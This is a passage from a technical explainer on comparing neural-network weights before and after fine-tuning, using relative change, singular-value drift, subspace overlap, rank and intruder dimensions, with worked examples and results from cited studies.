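Here $\sigma(W)$ lists the singular values of $W$ from largest to smallest. The drift cannot exceed the relative change, so an 8% update causes at most 8% drift.

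A rotation shows how far the measures can differ. Start again with 4 and 3 on the diagonal, and turn every output by 30 degrees:

$$W_{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.866 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.866 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3.46 & -1.50 \\ 2.00 & 2.60 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are still 4 and 3, so the drift is zero, although the relative change is 52%. The strongest output direction has turned by 30 degrees, which gives a squared cosine of 0.75. The input directions have not moved, so their squared cosine is 1. The overlap for $k = 1$ is the average of these two squared cosines, 0.875.

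If the outputs turned by 90 degrees instead, the overlap would be 0.5. A value of 0.5 can therefore mean that one side is intact and the other completely replaced, or that both sides are half preserved. Reporting the two sides separately distinguishes these cases.

Doubling every weight produces a relative change and a drift of 100% each, but the overlap is still 1 because the directions have not changed.

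*Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) compares real models before and after fine-tuning. In most cases, both the leading directions and the singular values change little. The exceptions are mainly models pretrained on images and text together and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset.

### How far an update can turn the leading directions

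Wedin's theorem limits the rotation. If $\theta$ is the largest principal angle on either side, then

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_2}{\sigma_k(W_{\text{old}}) - \sigma_{k+1}(W_{\text{new}})}$$

as long as the denominator is positive. The numerator is the update's spectral norm. The denominator is the gap between the weakest direction inside the leading group and the strongest one outside it. A small update can turn the leading group a long way only if the gap is small too.

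In the rotation example, the update's spectral norm is 2.07 and the gap is 4 − 3 = 1. The bound on the sine of the angle is therefore 2.07, which is useless because no sine exceeds 1. If the second singular value were 1 instead of 3, the gap would be 3 and the bound would be 0.69, so the angle could be at most 44 degrees. The true angle is 30 degrees.

In their study of RL, Zhu and colleagues write the bound with both singular values taken from the old matrix. This makes little difference for very small updates, but it is incorrect in general. For example, if a diagonal matrix's entries change from 4 and 3 to 3.4 and 3.6, the update's spectral norm is 0.6 and the old gap is 1, so their version allows a sine of at most 0.6. But the strongest direction has turned by 90 degrees, whose sine is 1. Wedin's version correctly gives 0.6 / (4 − 3.4) = 1.

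For real weight matrices, the bound is often uninformative. The first 33 singular values lie between the largest one and zero, so the average gap between neighbours is at most about 3% of the largest. Most gaps are probably much smaller. In a random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the gap after the 32nd value is less than 0.1% of the largest. The theorem can guarantee that a leading subspace survived, but when the bound is uninformative, only measuring the angles shows whether the subspace rotated.

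### Random updates of the same size

A low overlap might simply mean that the update was large. To check, Turkoglu and colleagues replaced each update with a random matrix of the same Frobenius norm and measured the overlap again. They did this for seven satellite-image models fine-tuned to recognise crops, averaging over 20 random draws.

| | Overlap, attention | Overlap, MLP |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 0.388 | 0.366 |
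| After random updates of equal norm | 0.667 | 0.721 |

Fine-tuning disturbed the leading directions far more than a random update of the same size did. In one model, CROMA, the MLP overlap was 0.074 after fine-tuning and 0.698 after the random update. Presto was the only exception, with slightly more overlap after fine-tuning, but the 32 directions compared are a quarter of its width.

This is probably partly because a random update spreads its norm over all directions, so none of them is strong enough to displace a leading one, while fine-tuning updates put more of their norm into a few directions. Fine-tuning updates may also act on the leading directions in particular. This control can't separate the two effects, but a control that kept the update's singular values and randomised only its directions could.

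The updates in this test also averaged about 90% of the size of the weights, so the result may not carry over to a language model whose weights moved by 5%. Still, the result contrasts with Altaf's control on language models, where random updates changed the effective rank of the weights more than real ones did. It seems that real updates can rotate the directions while largely preserving their strengths.

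High overlap can mean that fine-tuning taught the model too little, as it did for Presto at low learning rates. When Turkoglu and colleagues raised the rate, Presto's accuracy kept improving while its overlap kept falling. Overlap does seem to reflect something about what the network computes, though. Across a small sample of five satellite-image models fine-tuned on another task, it had a correlation of 0.92 with how similar the models' internal features were before and after fine-tuning.

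### Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning

RL seems to leave the leading directions much closer to where they were than SFT does. Zhu and colleagues measured principal angles and singular-value drift in three settings:

- Qwen3-8B, which had gone through SFT and then RL
- a 1.5-billion-weight model with more than 3,000 steps of RL, compared with the SFT that had produced it
- Qwen3-14B, with SFT and RL applied separately to the same base model

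In all three pairs, RL caused little rotation and barely changed the singular values, while SFT clearly caused more rotation and larger changes to the singular values. That includes the 14B pair, whose two versions were about equally good at maths. RL-trained agents and models trained with DPO also showed little rotation.

RL may turn the leading directions less than SFT does only because its updates are usually much smaller (about a thirtieth of the size in OLMo 2). An update of the same shape turns these directions less when it is smaller. Zhu and colleagues did not compare their updates with random ones of equal norm, so the angles they measured don't show that RL avoids the leading directions.

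Their claim that SFT "distorts the spectrum" also needs context. Qi and colleagues found a cosine similarity of more than 0.9999 between the singular values before and after every stage of post-training. Apart from any uniform rescaling, the singular values can therefore have drifted by at most about 1.4%. SFT can cause several times as much drift as RL and still change the spectrum very little.

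Qi and colleagues found that RL after SFT mostly added a new, much smaller rotation rather than undoing the rotation from SFT. They wrote both updates in terms of the base model's singular directions, so that the diagonal entries of an update rescale those directions and the off-diagonal entries turn them. The off-diagonal parts of the SFT and RL updates were almost perpendicular, or very slightly opposed. When SFT and RL started separately from the same base model, their rotations were considerably more alike.

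Zhu and colleagues also looked at individual weights. They rebuilt each original matrix from its leading directions alone and called the largest entries of the result "principal weights", since these entries carry most of the leading structure. The weights that RL changed overlapped with the principal weights less than expected by chance, and the overlap fell further when the researchers excluded principal weights that were also close to zero.

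Rounding in bf16 could produce this on its own, because principal weights tend to be large, and large weights need larger updates before their stored values change. Excluding the small principal weights leaves a group that needs even larger updates.

A better test is to train only some of the weights. Zhu and colleagues ran RL on the 1.5B model with different sets frozen and averaged the scores on four maths tests:

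| Weights trained | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal only | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal only | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small only | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random selection | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training only the principal weights worked worst, scoring about 1.5 points below training the same number of other weights. This supports the idea that the principal weights matter less for RL. But the gaps are modest, and no repeat runs are reported. There is also no comparison with training a random 50% of the weights, and rounding may have slowed the principal-only run too.

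Another test used PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts its thin matrices from the leading directions of the original weights. If RL works better away from those directions, PiSSA should do no better than ordinary LoRA. It showed no clear advantage, and at higher learning rates its training often collapsed earlier.

### The three-gate explanation

Zhu and colleagues propose that three "gates" shape an RL update:

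1. **KL anchor.** Each RL step trains on the model's own answers and can change its output probabilities only slightly.
2. **Model geometry.** Pretraining leaves some directions in which a small change in the weights strongly affects the output, and others in which it hardly matters. The step goes mostly into the second kind, away from the leading singular directions.
3. **Precision.** Storage in bf16 hides the smallest changes, so the update looks sparse.

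*On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) stresses that this account is meant to explain why RL updates avoid the leading directions, not just why they are small.

The mathematics behind the first gate concerns a single step. If the step changes the output by a KL divergence of at most $K$, and $\mu$ is the lowest sensitivity of the output to any direction the step uses, then for small steps the weights move by at most about

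$$\lVert \Delta \rVert \le \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

This limit allows larger moves in directions where the output is less sensitive. If $\mu$ is 100 times smaller, the weights can move 10 times as far. The limit is therefore loosest in the directions that the second gate favours. It also applies only to a single step, so thousands of small steps can add up to a large change.

The second gate is still a conjecture. A limit on how far the output may change allows large weight changes in directions that barely affect the output, but it doesn't prove that training makes them. Measuring sensitivity directly would have taken too much computation, so Zhu and colleagues used principal weights as a stand-in, relying on earlier experiments in which disturbing those weights badly damaged a model's reasoning.

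Their strongest evidence is the rotation experiment described earlier. After they rotated the matrices in two layers, RL no longer changed the usual weights there, and they concluded that the pretrained geometry is the source of the pattern. But the experiment doesn't test whether RL avoids the leading directions. Rotating a matrix's outputs leaves its singular values unchanged and turns all its output directions together, so the same directions still lead, in new coordinates. An RL update that avoided them before the rotation could still avoid them afterwards while changing different entries.

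Later work supports part of the claim. According to *GCPO* (2026), earlier studies agree that the total RL update over a whole run lies mostly outside the leading subspaces. But *GCPO* also tracks training step by step and finds that the updates' overlap with those subspaces occasionally spikes, often shortly before accuracy on held-out problems falls. Deliberately amplifying the overlap lowered accuracy, and more amplification lowered it further. So RL sometimes disturbs the leading directions, and comparing only the first and last checkpoints can miss this.

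### Intruder dimensions

A low-rank update can change a matrix's leading directions more than a full-rank update of the same norm. For example, a random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with entries of typical size 0.02 has a Frobenius norm of 82 and a largest singular value of 2.56. Adding a single random direction of strength 2.56 is a relative change of only 3%, but it gives the matrix a new strongest direction. A full-rank random update of the same norm has a largest singular value of about 0.08, which is too small to do that.

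Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found such new directions in real models and called them intruder dimensions. Their procedure is:

1. Compute the SVD of a weight matrix before and after fine-tuning.
2. Take each of the 10 strongest output directions of the new matrix.
3. Find its highest cosine similarity with any output direction of the old matrix, strong or weak.
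4. If the highest similarity is below a threshold, such as 0.5, count the direction as an intruder.
5. Add up the intruders over all the matrices.

A new direction can be unlike every old one even when the old ones together span the whole space, because it can combine a small amount of each. In three dimensions, its highest cosine with any old direction must be at least 0.58, but in 4,096 dimensions it can be as low as 1/64, or 0.016.

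The intruder count can include directions that are only mixtures of old ones. An equal mixture of five old leading directions has a cosine of only 0.45 with each, so it would count as an intruder at a threshold of 0.5 even though it lies entirely within the old leading subspace. Subspace overlap would show that, so it helps to compute both.

Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders in LoRA models but almost none among the 10 strongest directions after full fine-tuning. In Llama-2 7B, intruders appeared at LoRA ranks up to 256 but not at rank 2,048. In the much smaller RoBERTa, they appeared consistently up to rank 16. Across the whole spectrum of a model trained on code, however, LoRA and full fine-tuning produced similar numbers of intruders, perhaps because code is so different from ordinary text.

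The number of intruders depends on both the LoRA's permitted rank, $r$, and the constant that scales its update, which here was $\alpha/r$. With $\alpha$ fixed at 8, even high-rank LoRAs had many intruders, and their updates had a much lower effective rank than with $\alpha = 2r$. Higher learning rates also produced more intruders.

In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) use a matrix's original singular values to predict how strong an update must be before an intruder appears. The prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold in 82% of the layers they tested. Full fine-tuning spread its update so widely that it stayed far below the threshold in every layer.

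Models with more intruders tended to forget more of their pretraining. Across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates and training lengths, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and the loss on pretraining text was 0.97. For Llama-2 7B, it was 0.59. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the trained task in either model.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix without retraining. In a Llama-2 model trained on maths with rank 256, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered maths accuracy by only 0.1%. In the rank-16 version, the same reduction removed 46.5% of the forgetting but lowered accuracy by 15%. When they weakened neighbouring pretrained directions in RoBERTa instead, forgetting increased. Xie and Alanwar's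 results also link intruders to forgetting. When they compared updates of equal norm, forgetting depended on the layers that had crossed the intruder threshold.

After training on a single task, LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both methods reached the same accuracy. Full fine-tuning must therefore cause forgetting in some other way, and a model without intruders may still have forgotten a lot. But when the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, LoRA added new intruders with each task and forgot more than full fine-tuning, and the lowest ranks forgot the most.

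Permitted rank doesn't always matter, though. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports almost the same amount of forgetting for ranks from 1 to 32, as long as successive tasks use nearly perpendicular directions. One likely reason is that the LoRA gradients had an effective rank close to 1 whatever the permitted rank. The pattern held only approximately on real benchmarks.

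### Directions that move while singular values stay

Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026), in *Diffract*, found that continued pretraining hardly changes the singular values, even though it uses far more data than most fine-tuning. They trained OLMo 2 models of 1, 7 and 13 billion weights on another 10 to 50 billion tokens of maths, code, instructions or general text. This mostly changed the directions.

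They confirmed this with a transplant. After training a model on maths, they put the old singular values back and kept the new directions:

$$\widetilde{W} = U_{\text{new}}\,\Sigma_{\text{old}}\,V_{\text{new}}^{\top}$$

The model's accuracy on GSM8K did not change, so that accuracy did not depend on the new singular values. Singular values still matter, because a model's performance fell almost to zero when the researchers shuffled all of its singular values among its directions.

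Training on maths turned the directions most, and training on general text, which resembles the original pretraining data, turned them least. Within attention matrices, the directions that changed most were in narrow peaks of the spectrum, where many singular values are nearly equal. Wedin's theorem suggests that this is because directions mix easily when the gaps between their singular values are small. Borodin and colleagues compared directions one by one, so some of the turning they measured may be mixing among directions whose shared subspace stayed the same. They also studied only OLMo models, all trained with the same optimiser.

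How far directions turn is a poor guide to which changes matter. The researchers restored attention heads to their pretrained state one after another and could undo up to 60% of the head updates without a measurable loss. Choosing heads by how far their directions had turned worked little better than choosing at random. In the 1B model, ranking heads by how much further they had turned in maths training than in training on general text worked much better.

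## Combining the measures into a verdict

Size, rank and overlap can each be misleading alone, but together they usually narrow the plausible interpretations to one or two. The table lists the main combinations. Its size ranges are rough and fit the examples below, but nobody has tested them as boundaries.

| Relative change | Overlap of leading directions | Rank of the update | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
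| A few percent | Close to 1 | Low or high | Small update, and a concentrated one if the rank is low |
| Roughly 20% to 40% | High | High | Broad adjustment on a preserved base |
| Near or above 100% | Low | Low or high | Rewrite |
| Near or above 100% | High | Low or high | Mainly rescaling, or a change in the weaker directions |
| A few percent | Low | Low | A few strong new directions, or old ones that were nearly tied in strength |

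A large change with high overlap can have at least two very different causes. Suppose a diagonal matrix has one entry of 10 and a hundred entries of 1. Doubling every entry gives a relative change of 100%, and flipping the sign of the hundred small entries gives 141%. Both edits leave the strongest direction where it was, so the overlap for $k = 1$ is 1. The cosine between the old and new matrices distinguishes the two edits, since it is 1 after the doubling and 0 after the sign flips. Singular-value drift also distinguishes them, since it is 100% after the doubling and 0% after the sign flips.

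A large update can also strengthen directions that were already strong. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* describes matrices in which the largest singular value of the update was about as large as that of the original weights. The leading direction barely changed because the update pointed the same way. These matrices were exceptions, and in general the size of the update best predicted whether the leading directions were preserved.

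A small change with low overlap should be rare. One intruder dimension adds little to the norm, but it also displaces only one of the 32 old directions used to measure overlap, which lowers the overlap by about 0.03.

### Classifying real models

Turkoglu and colleagues measured size, rank and overlap on the same fine-tunes, so their results are a good test of the table. They fine-tuned DINOv3, a general vision model, on VOC, a task of outlining objects in photographs, and the other seven, all satellite-image models, on TimeMatch, a crop-recognition task. Each cell gives the attention value first and the MLP value second. Effective rank is a share of the maximum, and a random update scores roughly 0.9.

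| Model and task | Relative change | Overlap | Effective rank | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, VOC | 2.1% / 2.0% | 0.998 / 0.999 | 0.05 / 0.07 | 77.5 |
| Tessera, TimeMatch | 42% / 41% | 0.716 / 0.836 | 0.76 / 0.84 | 87.9 |
| Presto, TimeMatch | 143% / 106% | 0.715 / 0.759 | 0.42 / 0.52 | 70.0 |
| SSL4EO-MAE, TimeMatch | 64% / 83% | 0.437 / 0.310 | 0.70 / 0.71 | 84.3 |
| Prithvi-2, TimeMatch | 65% / 73% | 0.327 / 0.175 | 0.60 / 0.71 | 86.6 |
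| AnySat, TimeMatch | 85% / 95% | 0.217 / 0.224 | 0.64 / 0.70 | 86.9 |
| DOFA, TimeMatch | 85% / 88% | 0.188 / 0.182 | 0.59 / 0.70 | 86.2 |
| CROMA, TimeMatch | 133% / 145% | 0.116 / 0.074 | 0.59 / 0.63 | 85.6 |

**DINOv3** is the easiest case. Its weights moved by about 2%, its leading directions barely changed, and the update uses few directions, so the update is small and concentrated. The original directions also seem to have been enough for the task. Training only the singular values, with all the singular directions frozen, gave a score of 81.4, higher than full fine-tuning did.

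**Tessera** changed by about 40%, with an effective rank not far below that of noise, but kept most of its leading directions. It is therefore a broad adjustment on a largely preserved base. The base is not perfectly preserved, since a random update of the same size would have left the overlap at 0.871 and 0.954.

The weather model Aurora is a cleaner example. Its developers adapted it from forecasting on a 0.25-degree grid to a finer 0.1-degree one. This changed the weights by 22% to 24%, with an effective rank of 0.53 in attention and 0.76 in the MLP, but the overlap was still 0.902 and 0.953. Fine-tuning the same starting model at its original resolution was a small update that changed the weights by only about 6%, with an overlap above 0.99.

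Presto seems to be a large change with preserved overlap, but the model is so narrow that the overlap is doubtful. When 4 directions are compared instead of 32, the overlap drops to roughly 0.2, which is closer to a rewrite. Tessera is equally narrow, but the researchers reported a large drop only for Presto.

**CROMA** is a clear rewrite. The update is larger than the original weights, and the attention overlap of 0.116 is not far above the 0.03 expected for two unrelated matrices of width 1,024.

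A largely rewritten model can still perform well. CROMA, for example, recognises crops with 85.6% accuracy. Six of the seven TimeMatch models scored between 84.3% and 87.9%, although their overlaps ranged from 0.07 to 0.84. A rewrite also doesn't mean that pretraining was wasted, since on average across models, starting from pretrained weights gave better results on TimeMatch than starting from random ones.

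The rewrite may not have been necessary, though. A rank-8 LoRA reached 85.4%, while training only the singular values reached 73.7%, so the task needed some new directions, but perhaps not many. The researchers didn't measure overlap for the LoRA version, so it may also have displaced some leading directions.

A network can also keep a high overlap and perform poorly. Turkoglu and colleagues fine-tuned CROMA's radar encoder on MADOS, a set of optical images of marine pollution. The radar encoder changed less than CROMA's optical encoder (28% compared with 46%) and kept a fairly high overlap, but it scored only 40.7, against 63.6 for the optical encoder.

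The verdict applies only to the fine-tune that was measured, because the same model can change by different amounts on different tasks. For example, CROMA's optical encoder changed by about 45% when fine-tuned on MADOS, with an attention overlap of 0.545. When fine-tuned on PASTIS, a crop-mapping task, it changed by more than 90%, with an overlap of 0.239.

To test whether satellite tasks require larger changes than photographs do, the researchers fine-tuned DINO models and satellite models on the same satellite tasks, with the same colour channels and training recipe. DINOv3 kept an overlap of 0.972 on MADOS and 0.755 on FLAIR-2, a land-cover task, more than any satellite model did. It also scored highest on both tasks. Its predecessor, DINOv2, had the lowest overlap on both, at 0.613 and 0.121. The amount of change therefore depends on the starting model as well as the task. The comparison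 isn't entirely fair, because the two DINO models were larger than most of the satellite models.

### Why rank alone misclassifies language models

Altaf's figures for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models allow comparisons between fine-tunes of the same base. Stable rank is given as a percentage of its maximum, and noise scores about 43% for both bases.

| Base | Later model | Relative change | Stable rank |
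|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Instruct | 7.8% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Coder | 89% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Instruct | 1.2% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Coder | 92% | 19.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Math | 156% | 20.0% |

Coder-0.5B's weights moved more than 11 times as far from the smaller base as the instruct model's did, but by rank alone Coder-0.5B would look like the more targeted modification. For the larger base, the instruct update is both smaller and more concentrated. Lower rank therefore doesn't consistently indicate either a smaller or a larger change.

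Stable rank can mislead when used as a shortcut for judging the size of an update. Larger updates tend to have a higher stable rank across all 13 of Altaf's released pairs, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. But the highest stable rank belongs to the Qwen2.5-0.5B instruct model, an ordinary release with an ordinary amount of change. Altaf doesn't know why that update is so spread out.

Qi and colleagues' measurements contain a similar reversal. They report stable rank as a number of directions, which is hard to compare across models of different widths, but Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B have attention and MLP matrices of the same shapes. SFT changed the Mistral model by 3.8%, and the update had an average stable rank of 20. A different SFT run changed the Llama model by 1.9%, but that update had a stable rank of 64, about three times as high.

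Size and rank together still don't settle every case. Some SFT updates are much larger than the 1% to 13% of Altaf's instruct models. Qi and colleagues found a change of 25% in OLMo 3 7B Think and 29% in Klear-Reasoner-8B, both trained to reason at length. The singular values kept almost exactly the same profile, so most of the change must be in the directions. The update could be a broad adjustment that preserved the base, or it could have displaced many of the leading directions. Only the subspace overlap would show which, and the study doesn't include it.

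The same gap affects the Qwen specialists. Their updates are large enough for a rewrite, and their cosines with the base models are only 0.20 to 0.60, but Altaf didn't measure overlap. Some of the change may also be growth. If the new weights have $q$ times the norm of the old ones and a cosine of $c$ with them, the relative change $r$ satisfies

$$r^2 = 1 + q^2 - 2qc$$

For the maths model, $r$ is 1.56, so any cosine between 0.20 and 0.60 puts $q$ between about 1.4 and 1.9. The weights have therefore become considerably larger and changed direction. The model is probably a rewrite, but these figures don't support a firmer verdict.

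### Checking overlap against internal features

Overlap describes matrices, and it would be of little use if it were unrelated to what the network computes. To check this, Turkoglu and colleagues ran the same held-out images from MADOS through five satellite models before and after fine-tuning, and recorded the vectors that each block produced for each image patch. They compared the two sets with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that is high when patches with similar vectors before fine-tuning still have similar vectors afterwards.

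This comparison produced the 0.92 correlation mentioned earlier between overlap and feature similarity. That is encouraging, but with only five models, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. The images also came from the dataset used for fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show whether features for other kinds of image survived.

There is less reason to treat overlap as a measure of quality. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis* found no consistent link between the stability of the leading directions and performance on the new task. In a control experiment from the same paper, fine-tuning a model on random labels changed the leading directions substantially, so fine-tuning doesn't always preserve them. Whether they survive seems to depend on the new task having something in common with what the model already learned.

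### What an average can hide

Suppose fine-tuning a 28-layer model leaves 27 layers with an overlap of 0.99 but reduces the other to 0.1. The average is still 0.96, which looks like a small update even though one layer has been almost completely rewritten.

The same thing can happen inside a single matrix. In a query matrix with 16 attention heads of equal norm, let one head change by 40% and the others by 5%. The relative change of the whole matrix is

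$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40^2 + 15 \times 0.05^2}{16}} \approx 0.11$$

or 11%, which describes none of the heads.

Real models do change unevenly like this. When Borodin and colleagues continued training an OLMo 2 model that had already seen 4 trillion tokens, a few heads changed far more than the rest. Some changed regardless of the new text's subject, and others changed only for a particular subject, such as maths. In a model pretrained on just 20 billion tokens, the heads changed much more evenly. An average may therefore hide more of the unevenness in a thoroughly pretrained model, which is the kind people usually fine-tune.

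The layers that change most differ between models, so there is no reliable rule about where to look. In the satellite models, overlap averaged 0.58 in the first sixth of the network, about 0.51 through the early and middle layers, and 0.66 in the last sixth, so the later layers were the best preserved. But *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis* found more turning in the deeper layers of its language and vision models, and Borodin and colleagues also found larger MLP changes in later layers.

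Stable rank can also vary by matrix type. In Altaf's instruction fine-tune of Qwen2.5-0.5B, it stayed between 9.1% and 10.3% in every quarter of the network's depth. But it was 3.2% in the query matrices and 25.1% in the value matrices, or 13% and 47% of the stable rank of noise with the same shape. The model's average of 9.7% describes neither type well.

Turkoglu and colleagues also found that MLP updates had a higher effective rank than attention updates in all 38 combinations of model and dataset. It makes sense to at least report attention and MLP matrices separately. A plot by layer is better, and listing the few matrices or heads that changed most takes almost no extra work.

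### How the settings affect the verdict

The same model and task can produce a small update or a rewrite depending on the learning rate. Turkoglu and colleagues fine-tuned AnySat and Presto on TimeMatch at a range of rates. The overlap was about 0.9 at the lowest rate and fell below 0.25 within one to two orders of magnitude. AnySat was most accurate at the default rate, where it lost most of its leading directions, but lower rates preserved more of them and reduced accuracy only slightly. DINOv3 was far less sensitive. Its overlap stayed above 0.93 and its relative change never exceeded 15% across learning rates spanning almost two orders of magnitude.

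So one fine-tune is weak evidence about whether a model *can* learn a task without losing its structure. A few runs at different learning rates would be better evidence, if each run's accuracy is reported with its overlap.

The researchers also trained DINOv3 for 100 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 10, with twice the usual learning rate. On VOC, the final overlap was still 0.989 and the relative change was under 6%. But between epochs 10 and 100, the update became broader, with its effective rank tripling from 0.105 to 0.314, and the model got worse, with its score on validation images falling from 78.0 to 74.0. The overlap alone would have given little sign of either change.

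Comparing 32, 64 or 128 directions made almost no difference for the general vision models, but for the satellite models the choice sometimes changed which of two models seemed better preserved. The usual alternative is to compare a fixed share of each matrix's width instead of a fixed number of directions. This lowered the overlap on MADOS by only 0.03 on average, but it can matter a lot for a narrow model, as it did for Presto.

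A vision model needs an added decoder to turn its features into an answer. Replacing a very simple decoder with one of about 40 million weights changed the overlap in the main network by only 0.02 to 0.07 on tasks with single images, but by about 0.3 on tasks with a series of images. On PASTIS, every model had a higher overlap with the larger decoder, perhaps because some of the learning took place in the decoder instead of the main network.

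Nobody has validated cutoffs that work across model families. Turkoglu and colleagues propose none, Borodin and colleagues limit their conclusions to the OLMo family, and the cutoffs built into comparison tools are one developer's convention. A fixed cutoff would also treat very different situations alike. An overlap of 0.75 was the best result of any model on FLAIR-2, but it would be extremely low for DINOv3 on VOC.

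Reference points are a better basis for a verdict. The most useful are other fine-tunes of the same base model, measured in the same way. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the change is 8% for the instruct release and 89% for the Coder release, so a new fine-tune with a change of 10% is clearly closer to the instruct release. A random update of the same norm gives a second reference point.

### A reporting template

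The template below lists what a reader needs to check a verdict. The last column fills it in for the Qwen2.5-0.5B instruct model using Altaf's figures, and the gaps show the measurements still needed.

| Item | What to report | Qwen2.5-0.5B → instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Descent | Exact name and revision of both checkpoints, and the cosine between them | Cosine of at least 0.99 |
| Size | Relative change, and whether it is pooled over weights or averaged over matrices | 7.8% |
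| Rounding | Number format, exact-zero share, and share of directions above the rounding floor | 2.2% exact zeros; 97% of directions above the floor |
| Rank | Stable rank and effective rank, each with its noise baseline | Stable rank 28.0%, noise 43.4%; no effective rank |
| Strong directions | Average number per matrix above the noise edge | 22 |
| Preserved structure | Overlap for input and output directions, with $k$, the matrix width, and the overlap after a random update of equal norm | No figure |
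| Location | Size, rank and overlap by layer and matrix type, with the most-changed matrices or heads named | No figure |
| Training | Method, learning rate, number of steps and amount of data, where known | No figure |
| Task performance | Score before and after, on the task the fine-tune was for | No figure |
| Verdict | The closest pattern, the reference models used, and any missing measure | Small update by size, spread over many directions; survival of the leading directions unknown |

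## Why a small weight change can have a large effect

A relative change of 3% to a matrix alters its output by about 3% for a random input, but for certain inputs the same change can add a term twice as large as the matrix's usual output.

### One strong direction

If a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix $W$ has random entries with variance 1/4,096, the typical entry has magnitude 1/64. The Frobenius norm of $W$ is then 4,096/64 = 64, and its spectral norm is about 2. A random input of length 1 produces an output of length about 1.

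We now add an update with a single direction, $\Delta W = 2uv^{\top}$, where $u$ and $v$ have length 1. Its Frobenius and spectral norms are both 2, so the relative change is 2/64, or 3.1%. If the input has length 1 and a cosine of $c$ with $v$, the update adds a vector of length $2|c|$ to the output. A random update with the same Frobenius norm has a spectral norm of only about 0.06.

| Input of length 1 | Usual output | Added by the one-direction update | Added by the random update |
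|---|---|---|---|
| Along $v$ | 1 | 2 | 0.03 |
| Cosine of 0.25 with $v$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Random | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The bottom row is the same for both updates because, for a random input $x$ of length 1 in $n$ dimensions,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W x\rVert^2 = \frac{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F^2}{n}$$

The same formula holds for $W$, so relative change is the typical effect on random inputs, whatever the shape of the update. Testing the matrix on random vectors would not distinguish the two updates. A random input's cosine with $v$ is typically 1/64, so a cosine of 0.25 is 16 standard deviations from zero and would practically never occur by chance.

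Real weights differ from this random model because training gives them strong directions. To match the strongest direction of $W$, a one-direction update needs a relative change of 1 divided by the square root of $W$'s stable rank. For the random matrix, that is 1/√1,024, or 3.1%. In the 896-wide query matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, Altaf found an average stable rank of 5.8% of the maximum, or about 52. A new direction would need a relative change of about 14% to match the strongest one in such a matrix, compared with 7% in a random matrix of the same width. The value matrices are much closer to random.

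Real updates fall between random noise and a single direction. In Altaf's instruction fine-tune, the strongest direction held 4.2% of the energy on average, so its size was about 20% of the update's norm. That share would be 100% for a one-direction update and about 8% for noise. The calculation above is therefore an extreme case. But the inputs that real updates act on are far from random, and training tends to align the updates with them.

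### Updates line up with their inputs

For a single training example, plain gradient descent changes a matrix by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, h^{\top}$$

Here $h$ is the vector that entered the matrix, $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. This update has one direction, and its input direction is $h$ itself. As Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, point out, it therefore has the largest effect it could have on the input that produced it:

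$$\lVert \Delta W h\rVert = \lVert \Delta W\rVert_2\, \lVert h\rVert$$

In the 4,096-wide matrix, a gradient update with a Frobenius norm of 1, or 1.6% of the matrix's own norm, can change the output for $h$ by as much as the output's usual length. A random update would need a norm of 64, or 100% of the matrix's norm, to do the same.

Training normally averages the gradients of many examples, which adds directions to each step. But Yang and colleagues found that in small image networks with layers 300 units wide, the stable rank of a training step stayed below 10 even for large batches, and the steps stayed well aligned with the incoming vectors.

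Their spectral scaling argument asks how large an update must be for a network's hidden units to change by a moderate amount, neither vanishing nor blowing up as the network gets wider. For a matrix with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs, the answer is that both spectral norms should grow in proportion to the same quantity:

$$\lVert W\rVert_2 \sim \sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}}, \qquad \lVert \Delta W\rVert_2 \sim \sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}}$$

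The spectral norms of a square matrix's random starting weights and of its update should both stay the same as the width $n$ grows. The Frobenius norm of the starting weights still grows as √n, because they have more directions, while that of an update with only a few directions hardly grows. The relative change needed for a given effect, measured as the ratio of the update's Frobenius norm to that of the starting weights, therefore shrinks as 1/√n. A network four times as wide needs half the relative change.

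The researchers checked this on networks between 16 and 4,096 units wide, trained to tell aeroplanes from cars in 200 photographs. With the recommended scaling, the hidden vectors changed by about the same proportion at every width, and so did the weights when measured by spectral norm. The weights' relative change measured by Frobenius norm fell as the networks got wider, so whether a wide network's weights "barely move" depends on the norm used.

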